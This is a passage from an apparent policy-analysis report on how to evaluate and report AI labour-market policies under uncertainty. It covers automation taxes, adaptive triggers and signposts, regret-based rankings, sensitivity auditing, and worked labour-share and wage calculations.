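The case for vertical automation depends heavily on machits' tasks and people's tasks being complements. In an illustrative calculation with a standard task model, machines do 40 percent of the work by value and their tasks become 10 percent cheaper relative to people's. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, buyers switch little, spending moves towards the work people do, and the labour share rises from 60 to about 61 percent. If the elasticity is 2, buyers switch readily to the cheaper machine tasks and the labour share falls to about 57 percent.

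Sytsma varied complementarity, so the finding is stronger than one based on a single value. It still covers only the range tested, and an economy in which machines' output easily replaces people's would need a separate check.

Korinek and colleagues' model gives some independent support. Its closest equivalent to vertical automation is a larger gain per task on work that AI already does, and for a given amount of AI use, a larger gain raises the average wage. But this model also assumes that tasks are complements, which is the assumption in question, so the two models agree partly because they share it.

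Other equations can favour other instruments. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose firms automate too much because each bears only part of the lost sales, compared several policies by whether they bring automation down to the level that maximises the firms' combined profit:

| Policy | Does it correct the excess automation? |
|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Fully |
| Retraining | Partly |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Partly |
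| Universal basic income | No |
| Tax on capital income | No |

A basic income supports people who lose their jobs, but a firm receives the same benefit from it whether or not it replaces the next worker. A tax on automation changes that decision directly. In one example, firms automate until the next job costs $65 to integrate instead of stopping at $35, so a tax of $30 per automated job closes the gap, leaving aside what the government does with the money. The comparison is a deliberately weak case for intervention because it gives no weight to workers' welfare. It also leaves out political feasibility and the other distortions a tax might cause.

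The tax falls on horizontal automation, so it fits Sytsma's asymmetric recommendation quite well. It conflicts with comprehensive support, which would subsidise the replacement of workers that the tax discourages. A government unsure which model to trust has a reason to prefer the targeted packages, although nobody has run the 81 packages through both models.

Officials would also have to tell the two kinds of automation apart. Sytsma calls for research on measures that could do this for individual firms or industries. Telling them apart may be difficult with AI, because one upgrade can bring both kinds. A better language model makes a company's existing chatbot cheaper to run and lets it take over calls that staff still handle.

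### Judgement in place of a model

Most work on AI policies that hold up across scenarios does not use simulation. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) end their comparison of long-term scenarios for the US economy by saying that robust policies would be especially valuable. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) argues that the case for starting to act does not depend on whether AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. Neither argument establishes which policies would hold up across scenarios.

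Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, take up that question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of work. They evaluate eleven policies on four criteria: people's agency and democratic power, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute's website. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the platform, which describes its essays as conversation starters.

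A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 policies under levels of disruption ranging from mild friction in the job market to a theoretical economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. In an invented example, a person with no earnings might receive $12,000 and lose 40 cents for each dollar earned, so someone earning $20,000 would still get $4,000. Payments rise automatically when wages fall, so the policy needs no trigger.

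Calling a strategy "least regret" is a stronger claim than calling it sensible, because calculating regret in the technical sense requires a result for every policy in every future, on a common scale. Human or automated evaluators can supply these results as scores, but the regrets are then only as reliable as the scores.

People can also judge policies as a group. In July 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies to Washington. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the participants considered two versions of 2030: a "Slow" future, in which gradual disruption brings shorter hours and unstable earnings, and a "Fast" future, in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. They looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either case, then voted on the most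 promising.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) sorts nine groups of ideas from outside economists and policy experts by how severe a disruption they suit. It lists four as suitable for nearly all scenarios: grants for on-the-job training, tax rules that favour keeping and retraining staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. The ideas are not necessarily Anthropic's own positions.

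The two exercises overlap, but not completely:

| Proposal | Anthropic's list | Washington workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nearly all scenarios | US groups favoured it in both futures; global groups mostly in the Slow one |
| Support for people who lose their jobs | Moderate disruption | More generous unemployment insurance among the better-supported US proposals |
| New taxes on AI or the wealth it creates | Moderate or fast-moving disruption | Well supported, with no agreement on the mechanism |
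| Public stakes in AI companies | Fast-moving disruption | Some US participants objected |

The disagreement over training shows what a model could add. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, construction, care and other non-office employers are short of workers and pay a third more than they would without AI, so training helps displaced office workers move into those jobs. In the workshop's Fast future, there are too few new jobs for everyone, so training can help much less. Whether training is robust therefore depends on whether other occupations grow. An analyst with a model could vary that growth, but the workshop fixed it in the description of each future.

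Comparing policies across only two futures also misses some combinations of outcomes. The workshop's US groups favoured taxing the wealth that AI creates, which would raise a lot of money if displacement came with rapid growth. In the combination from Korinek and colleagues' footnote, of heavy displacement and a much smaller gain in GDP, the tax would raise far less, though the need would be nearly as pressing.

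Published model results allow a rough test of one item on Anthropic's list, faster permits, which should make the supply of capital more responsive. Raising the capital supply elasticity from 1 to 3 improves the average wage by 3.7 percentage points in the substantial scenario and by 18.9 points in the extreme one, so in this model the policy helps workers in both. These results don't show how much faster permits would change the elasticity, but present delays are long. Anthropic reports that approval to connect a power plant to the US grid typically takes four to six years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in faster permits, though it also calls for serious study of taxes that would reduce its own profits.

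Judgement can cover things that these models leave out. The workshop discussed whether a legislature would pass a policy, whether workers would trust it, and whether a heavily indebted country could borrow to pay for it. Neither Korinek and colleagues' model nor Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's includes any of these factors. Participants also said that many of the solutions might be too small for the Fast future.

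*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports similar warnings from 26 tabletop games about AI-driven crises, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game thought displacement could overwhelm existing safety nets. The games were built around a crisis, which weakens the players' agreement as evidence.

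Conclusions from these exercises can't be traced to their assumptions. Two people may vote for the same policy because they imagine different futures, and a third may simply like it. Nobody can change one assumption and see how the vote would change. It is reasonable to use a workshop for step 1, which is to choose the goals, propose policies and rule out the impossible ones, and then use a model to find the conditions under which the remaining policies fail.

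### Adaptive plans and signposts

The trigger in the invented example does well because it lets the government decide later, with more information. Analysts call a policy like this an adaptive plan. It specifies what to do now, which trends to watch (called signposts), and what to do if they cross a given level.

Planners choose signposts by finding the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. A programme that starts when unemployment rises assumes that displaced workers will be counted as unemployed. The test with flexible pay showed that they might not be, so cognitive wages should be a signpost too. The next table gives signposts that governments and researchers can already track, with values from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. The adoption figures are the illustrative ones calculated from the scenarios' growth curves.

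| Signpost | Source of data | Modest, substantial, extreme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, mid-2027 | Census Bureau survey of firms | 12%, 16%, 19% | Counts firms that use AI, not tasks |
| Automation share, 2030 | AI companies' usage records | 50%, 75%, 90% | One company's users may not be typical |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, 2030 | Current Population Survey | 2.9%, 4.5%, 17.9% | Misses people who retire early or stop looking |
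| Cognitive wage relative to the path without AI, 2030 | Current Population Survey | 0.4%, −0.3%, −11.5% | The path without AI is an estimate |
| Labour share, 2030 | National accounts | 59.4%, 56.1%, 45.2% | Published measures differ by several points |

The first two signals change early and the others late. Anthropic was already reporting in October 2025 that people were increasingly handing whole tasks to its model Claude instead of working through them with it. A programme tied to such a signal would start before many people had lost their jobs, but it might also start when no job losses were coming. Unemployment gives fewer false alarms about hardship but leaves less time to prepare. A government can use both kinds of signal, for example by spending a little on planning and staff when adoption passes a set level, and paying benefits only when unemployment or wages pass a level of their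 own.

Some of the workshop's groups proposed such triggers for unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. American history partly supports both sides. Since the 1970s, extended unemployment benefits have switched on automatically in states with high unemployment, but Congress set up that system after improvising temporary extensions in two earlier recessions.

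The slow pace of legislation is a reason to write the trigger into law early. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to act. He says that Anthropic and other safety advocates have therefore focused on measures that keep options open or improve information, including collecting data on AI's effects on work, and that these are not enough. Better data make a trigger more accurate, but without a law specifying the response, officials would only monitor the signposts.

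The size of the response has to adapt as well as its timing. One proposal on Anthropic's list, by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, would give displaced workers training and other support. It is modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which has been closed to newly displaced workers since July 2022. The new programme would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with displacement. That starting budget is roughly 0.002 percent of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion. As an illustrative comparison, making up cognitive workers' losses in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, some 4,000 times as much. An agency designed to spend $700 million a year could not simply scale up that far, so a plan for severe futures needs a different instrument ready, such as direct payments through the tax system.

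### Hidden weights, missing options and the cost of caution

Mogensen and Thorstad warn that counting the futures in which a policy works amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Sytsma's summary even describes robustness as "the probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios".

In the invented example, the order of two of the policies depends on the mix of futures. Suppose the minimum acceptable result is 5 and the analyst has run 60 mild futures, 30 middling and 10 severe. Having no new programme passes in 60 percent of them and the fixed programme in 30 percent. With 20 mild, 30 middling and 50 severe futures, the fixed programme still passes in 30 percent, but having no new programme passes in only 20 percent. The rankings worth reporting are those that hold when the mix changes. The trigger, for example, comes first under both mixes, passing in 90 percent of futures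 under the first and 50 percent under the second.

Minimax regret avoids the problem of counting, because a future has the same effect whether it appears once or a thousand times. But a single extreme future can change the recommendation. If an analyst adds a catastrophic future in which the fixed programme scores −4, the trigger −12 and no new programme −20, the trigger's largest regret rises from 2 to 8 while the fixed programme's stays at 6, so the recommendation changes to the fixed programme. An analyst who adds such a future therefore needs evidence that it is plausible, and should tell readers if the result depends on it.

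A policy's regret also depends on which other policies it is compared with. Suppose someone proposes an income guarantee that scores −6 in the mild future, 0 in the middling one and 6 in the severe one. Its largest regret is 16, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the best result in the severe future from 0 to 6, which increases the trigger's largest regret to 7 and leaves the fixed programme's at 6. The rule now recommends the fixed programme instead of the trigger.

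If the government could never adopt the guarantee, the analyst should leave it out. If it could, the change shows that a policy can do better than the trigger in the severe future, and the analyst should go back to step 4 and design a better policy. A trigger that turned into an income guarantee in severe conditions might score 7, 5 and 4, for a largest regret of 3. Analysts can also repeat the ranking with each policy removed in turn, and report the raw scores next to the regrets, since the scores do not depend on which other policies are included.

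A search for robust policies may also favour caution, which can be expensive. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future of assistive AI with an "Agent World" of autonomous AI. Going without autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if doing so brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP, or 6 to 14 percent of it each year if spread evenly over 20 years without discounting.

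This loss comes from forgoing autonomous AI, however, not from preparing for it. A government can let AI spread and still have a benefit programme ready for the people it displaces. Robust decision making also does not always lead to cautious policies. Sytsma's best packages, for example, all strongly encourage one kind of automation.

How policies rank depends heavily on the decision rule. If the fixed programme's result in the mild future fell from 4 to 1, maximin would still choose it, because its worst result would still be 0. But its largest regret would rise from 6 to 9, making it worse by that measure than having no new programme.

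## Reporting conclusions that hold across the parameter space

A robust conclusion stays true when the disputed assumptions change. An analyst reporting one needs to state which assumptions were varied, how far, and in which models. Otherwise, readers can mistake a result that depends on one fixed input for a general finding about AI.

### Three kinds of finding

It helps to sort findings by how much of the parameter space they hold across. The examples here come from the productivity formula and the wage calculations based on Korinek and colleagues' model.

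| Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Holds in every future and model tried | With the ranges from the modest to the extreme scenario, a TFP gain above 10 percent by 2030 requires exposure above 0.35, adoption above 0.42 and a cost saving of at least 43 percent. This is true in both the simple formula and the exact equations. |
| Holds in a stated region | If AI does 12 percent of the economy's work, the average wage falls in all 12 grid futures with a capital supply elasticity of 1 or less and a gain per task of 0.45 or less. |
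| Undetermined | The input that matters most to productivity is exposure, adoption or the gain per task, depending on whose ranges the analyst uses. |

A finding can also hold in every future because nothing in the analysis could have made it fail. To check, the analyst can write down the opposite result before running the model, then look for inputs or a rival set of equations that could produce it. If there are none, the finding is an assumption built into the analysis. It may still be true, but the model runs are not evidence for it.

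Anthropic draws three conclusions from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios: AI increases GDP in every scenario, average wages rise, and workers receive a smaller share of income. All three describe the scenarios accurately, but readers may mistake them for general findings about AI.

### "AI raises GDP in every scenario"

In the model, the gain per task is never negative and weak spending cannot limit output, so no combination of inputs in the paper's ranges could lower GDP.

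An analyst could test the claim by allowing negative gains. Suppose AI assists with 12 percent of the economy's work, automates none of it and raises the cost of the assisted work by 10 percent, because staff spend more time checking AI's output than they save. In an illustrative calculation with the same equations, GDP is then about 1 percent lower than it would be without AI. Firms would probably give up such tools eventually, but they might take a while to notice the loss.

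The other test uses equations in which lost wages can reduce spending. With Fornaro and Wolf's equations and a fixed real interest rate, output in the extreme scenario is 27 percent lower than without AI. According to Anthropic, several economists who read the draft wanted it to be clearer that the model also leaves out the demand created by building data centres, which would raise spending.

The claim could be restated like this:

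In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 to 32.4 percent higher than without AI if AI lowers the cost of the work it is used for and spending keeps up with what the economy can produce. GDP could be lower if owners save much of their gains and neither investment nor policy makes up for the lost spending.

### "The average wage rises"

Scenario discovery has already shown that this claim can fail in the model. The claim depends on a capital supply elasticity of 3, an input that Korinek and colleagues describe as "neither measured nor a dimension of the scenarios". In an illustrative calculation that assumes full employment, an elasticity of 1 leaves the modest scenario's average wage almost exactly the same as without AI.

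The claim is doubtful even at an elasticity of 3. In a quarter of the 3,259 runs based on individual survey answers, the average wage gain was zero to the nearest percent, or negative. A fuller version would be:

With a capital supply elasticity of 3, the average wage in 2030 is 0.7 to 9.7 percent higher than without AI across Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. With an elasticity of 1, it is about the same in the modest scenario, but 1.6 percent lower in the substantial one and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. These averages exclude people without work. In the extreme scenario, office workers' pay falls by 11.5 percent even at the higher elasticity.

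### "The labour share falls"

The fall in the labour share looks like the safest of the three claims, because it occurs in all three scenarios and persists when Korinek and colleagues rerun the substantial and extreme scenarios with other capital supply elasticities, including an unlimited supply. But all these runs use a new-task ratio of 0.5 or less, meaning that AI creates at most one new task for people for every two it automates. The paper cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found a ratio of about one half for 1987 to 2017, but rough parity for 1947 to 1987.

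The following illustrative calculation uses the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI and raises the new-task ratio from 0 to 0.75. AI does 30 percent of people's tasks, the gain per task is 0.80, the automation share is 0.90 and the capital supply elasticity is 3. The calculation uses the paper's Proposition 1, which gives the exact solution for an economy with full employment.

1. Automated tasks become cheaper, so their share of spending shrinks to e^(−0.5 × 0.80) = 0.670 of its old size. The 0.5 is one minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks.
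2. New tasks return 0.75 to workers for every 1 that AI automates. The net shift towards capital is therefore 0.670 − 0.75 = −0.080.
3. AI automates 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of people's work, which accounted for 60 percent of spending. The shift is worth 0.6 × 0.27 × (−0.080) = −0.013, so capital's share falls from 0.400 to 0.387.
4. The rental price of capital rises by 0.039 in logs, or 4.0 percent. This multiplies capital's share by e^(0.5 × 0.039) = 1.020, giving 0.395.
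5. The labour share is 1 − 0.395 = 0.605, or 60.5 percent.

The 0.039 in step 4 is the price rise at which the supply of capital equals the demand for it. To check it, first calculate how many more workers non-office employers want, in logs:

n = −ln(1 − 0.30 × [1 − 0.75 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.670]) = 0.0805

Output rises by ln(0.605/0.6) + 2n = 0.170. Demand for capital rises by ln(0.395/0.4) + 0.170 − 0.039 ≈ 0.117, and supply rises by 3 × 0.039 = 0.117.

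In this future, AI raises GDP by about 18.5 percent and the average wage by 19.5 percent. Workers' share of income goes up slightly even though AI has automated more than a quarter of their former work. The same calculation for other new-task ratios gives:

| New tasks per task automated | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, % of income | 44.6 | 50.1 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 65.5 |

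The share stays at 60 percent when the ratio is about 0.72. At a ratio of 0, the share is 45.2 percent in the full model with unemployment and 44.6 percent without unemployment, so leaving it out makes little difference there.

The equations also imply that the labour share is certain to fall if the new-task ratio is below e^(−gain/2), which is 0.86 for a gain of 0.30 and 0.67 for a gain of 0.80. The share therefore falls in every future with ratios up to 0.5 and gains up to 0.80, and no simulation is needed to show this. The 3,259 survey runs could not test the claim either, because Korinek and colleagues kept the ratio at 0.25 throughout. At that ratio, the share could have risen only for a respondent who expected AI to cut the cost of a task by more than about 94 percent.

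Larger gains lower the ratio that workers need. If the gain is 1.6, as researchers estimated from conversations with Claude, and the supply of capital is unlimited, a ratio of 0.5 is enough to raise the labour share to 60.8 percent.

A sceptic could reply that AI able to do half of today's tasks would soon do most of the new ones too, so that heavy automation and a high new-task ratio would not occur together. That is a reasonable argument for a low ratio, but it is about the input and has to be made separately from the model's results. The claim then becomes:

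The labour share in 2030 is 45.2 to 59.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, compared with 60 percent without AI. In their full-employment equations, the share falls whenever AI creates fewer than two new tasks for people for every three it automates, if the gain per task is no more than 0.80. The share can rise if new tasks nearly keep pace with automation, as they did in the United States from 1947 to 1987.

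### How wide the ranges should be

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, objected to economists trying many statistical models and publishing their favourite. He wanted researchers to show how much an estimate changes across a class of reasonable models. He later added that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the range of results is "narrow enough to be useful".

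The labour share fails this test. With the extreme scenario's AI, new-task ratios from 0 to 0.5 give labour shares of 44.6 to 55.4 percent. The share falls at every ratio in that range, but the range excludes the American experience of the four decades after 1947. Ratios from 0 to 1 include that experience, but they give labour shares of 44.6 to 65.5 percent, so the share could rise or fall.

Critics pointed out that someone still has to choose the range. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that Leamer's method is arbitrary in exactly the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The criticism is fair when an analysis hides its ranges or does not defend them, but anyone who disputes a published limit, such as the 0.5 here, can replace it and recalculate.

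Another response is that economists should spend the effort on better evidence. According to *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, sensitivity analysis improved economists' habits, but studies built around real or natural experiments did far more to make their findings credible. Experiments can narrow the range for today's gain per task, but they cannot measure how many new tasks people will have in 2030, so forecasts for that year will still need ranges.

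### Auditing the assumptions

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) propose "sensitivity auditing", which means checking the whole modelling process, including who built the model, why, and what they left out. The title of their paper, *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, comes from a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him. Saltelli and colleagues think people sometimes use mathematical models in the same way.

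Two of their seven rules are to look for hidden assumptions and to look for inputs whose uncertainty someone has understated to make the result look firm. Their example is Yucca Mountain, a proposed American nuclear waste store. The safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found traces of atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year. Testing every value in the original range would not have revealed the problem.

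Another example is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers identified 35 assumptions behind it and rated each for its likely influence on the result and for the quality of its evidence. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. Some of the most doubtful were hidden in figures the modellers had taken from other fields.

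Analysts can rate the inputs to AI forecasts in the same way, starting with those that have a large effect and little evidence. For the labour share, the new-task ratio would rank near the top, because it changes the result by about 20 percentage points and the evidence for it comes from past technologies.

An audit also covers the modellers' interests. The paper by Korinek and colleagues comes from a company that sells AI. That is a good reason for people with other interests to help choose the parameter ranges, though it does not make the results wrong. Saltelli and colleagues recommend involving those affected by a decision as well as other experts.

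### Adding probabilities to a count of futures

Under the exact equations, the average wage falls in 18 of the 36 futures in the wage example. This does not mean that wages have a 50 percent chance of falling, because the count gives every value in the grid the same weight. Larger studies also use equal weights. Kwakkel and colleagues write that they assign no probabilities to their futures, but also that they treat each draw as equally likely.

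An analyst can help readers who still want a probability by reporting the counts separately for each value of the most disputed input. In this illustrative table, one reader expects capital to be plentiful and another expects it to be scarce.

| Capital supply elasticity | Futures in which the wage falls | Equal weights | Plentiful capital | Scarce capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 9 | 25% | 0% | 30% |
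| 1 | 6 of 9 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 of 9 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 of 9 | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| **Chance that the average wage falls** | | **50%** | **21%** | **61%** |

Each result is found by multiplying each weight by its count out of nine and adding the products. For the reader who expects plentiful capital, that is 0.10 × 6/9 + 0.20 × 3/9 + 0.70 × 1/9 = 0.21. The two readers disagree about the supply of capital and can see how much this changes the result. Other readers can use their own weights. The table still gives equal weight to each gain and automation share, so a careful analyst would say so and publish the full list of futures.

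Eisenhauer and colleagues report a result based on probabilities alongside results that do not use probabilities. In their example, two policies look equally good at the best estimate, but the second ranks higher under maximin, while the first ranks higher under minimax regret and under equal probabilities. Reporting all these results shows readers that the choice of policy depends on the decision rule.

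The probabilities should be no more precise than the evidence. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a scale from a full, well-defended probability distribution down to cruder statements, such as upper and lower bounds. For the capital supply elasticity in 2030, bounds are probably the most anyone can defend.

### What to disclose

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals, government agencies and regulators could require modellers to submit an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, together with a statement of the model's purpose, funding and assumptions. For a forecast of AI's economic effects, the list might look like this, with Korinek and colleagues' paper as an example:

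| What to disclose | What Korinek and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| The range of each input, and the evidence for both ends | Three values for each main AI input, with a source or reason |
| Inputs that stay fixed | A full list; among others, the survey runs fix capital supply and the new-task ratio |
| How inputs move together | All the AI inputs change together in the scenarios; the survey runs keep each person's combination of answers |
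| How the futures were chosen, and how many | Three scenarios and 3,259 survey runs |
| Sensitivity indices, with margins of error | None; capital supply and wage rigidity vary one at a time |
| Regions where a result appears, with coverage and density | None, but a formula for when the average wage falls |
| Results from other models | Comparisons with published forecasts, but no runs with rival equations |
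| Equations and code | All the equations and an online version of the model; Tabarrok was able to rerun the code |
| Purpose, funding and use of AI | An Anthropic working paper that acknowledges using Claude for research and writing |

This is more than most forecasters publish. The main gaps are the sensitivity indices, the regions and the rival equations. Other researchers could add all three because the code is available.

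Fixed inputs deserve special attention because readers rarely notice them. In Kozlova and Yeomans' review of investment studies, two thirds of the papers tested only two to five inputs, and 6 percent tested more than ten. Kwakkel and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of scenario precision", in which each further variable an analyst fixes makes a scenario more specific but increases the risk of missing a combination that matters.

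Reports should also give no more digits than the analysis supports. Anthropic gives the GDP gain in the extreme scenario as 32.4 percent. In the paper, that figure varies between 21 and 43 percent when only the capital supply elasticity is changed, so "roughly a third" would be better.

### When policymakers want one number

Many economists think such reporting is unrealistic because policymakers want a single figure. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, repeats a story that President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" when an economist gave him a forecast as a range.

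Manski has for years criticised analysts who express more certainty than they can justify, and *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) classifies the ways they do it. One is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts start from different assumptions and confidently make contradictory predictions. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66 percent productivity gain over ten years and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8 percent look like an example when a newspaper quotes them without their assumptions.

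Institutions sometimes need a single number. Dividing seats in the US Congress between the states requires one population figure for each state, and a budget requires one estimate of revenue. Manski accepts this but sees no reason to present the figure as exact. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicted that a healthcare bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the CBO also publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

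A budget office could treat AI similarly. It might base its revenue estimate on the substantial scenario's GDP gain of 8.3 percent, explain that this is a convention and not the most likely outcome, and show results for gains of 1.6 and 32.4 percent next to it. It should also show at least one case in which weak spending reduces output.

For other decisions, relying on a single number can lead to worse choices. Manski points out that someone who acts as if one forecast were certain has no reason to gather more information or to spread risk. A labour ministry that treats the 4.6 percent unemployment rate in the substantial scenario as certain has no reason to pay for better data on office wages, or to prepare a benefit programme for a rate of 11.9 percent.

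Policymakers who need a yes or no answer can still get one. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) can tell officials without qualification whether a product is safe, if the officials first define how much certainty "safe" requires. A finance ministry could likewise decide in advance to prepare for any outcome that appears under well-supported assumptions, and then ask whether unemployment above 10 percent is such an outcome.

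The public may cope with uncertainty better than advisers fear. Manski finds little psychological evidence that people in general cannot tolerate it. The EFSA guidance reports mixed evidence on trust, as openness about uncertainty lowered confidence in some studies and raised it in others. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes British experiments in which people's prior views on contested subjects such as immigration did not noticeably change how they reacted to uncertainty. But the experiments tested uncertainty about existing facts, and people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept.

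A more serious danger is that interested parties exploit uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues recall that tobacco companies exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking, and industry did the same to delay stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. A company that wanted to avoid paying for displaced workers could likewise point to the wide range of unemployment forecasts and argue for waiting. An analyst makes this harder by reporting both the range and which policies do well across it.

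Long lists of caveats do not help a minister either. A short briefing could give a single estimate if the decision needs one, the range around it, and the assumption most likely to change the decision. For wages, it might read: "We expect average pay to be about 2 percent higher in 2030 because of AI. It could be anywhere from 9 percent lower to 10 percent higher, and it is more likely to fall if data centres and power lines are built slowly."
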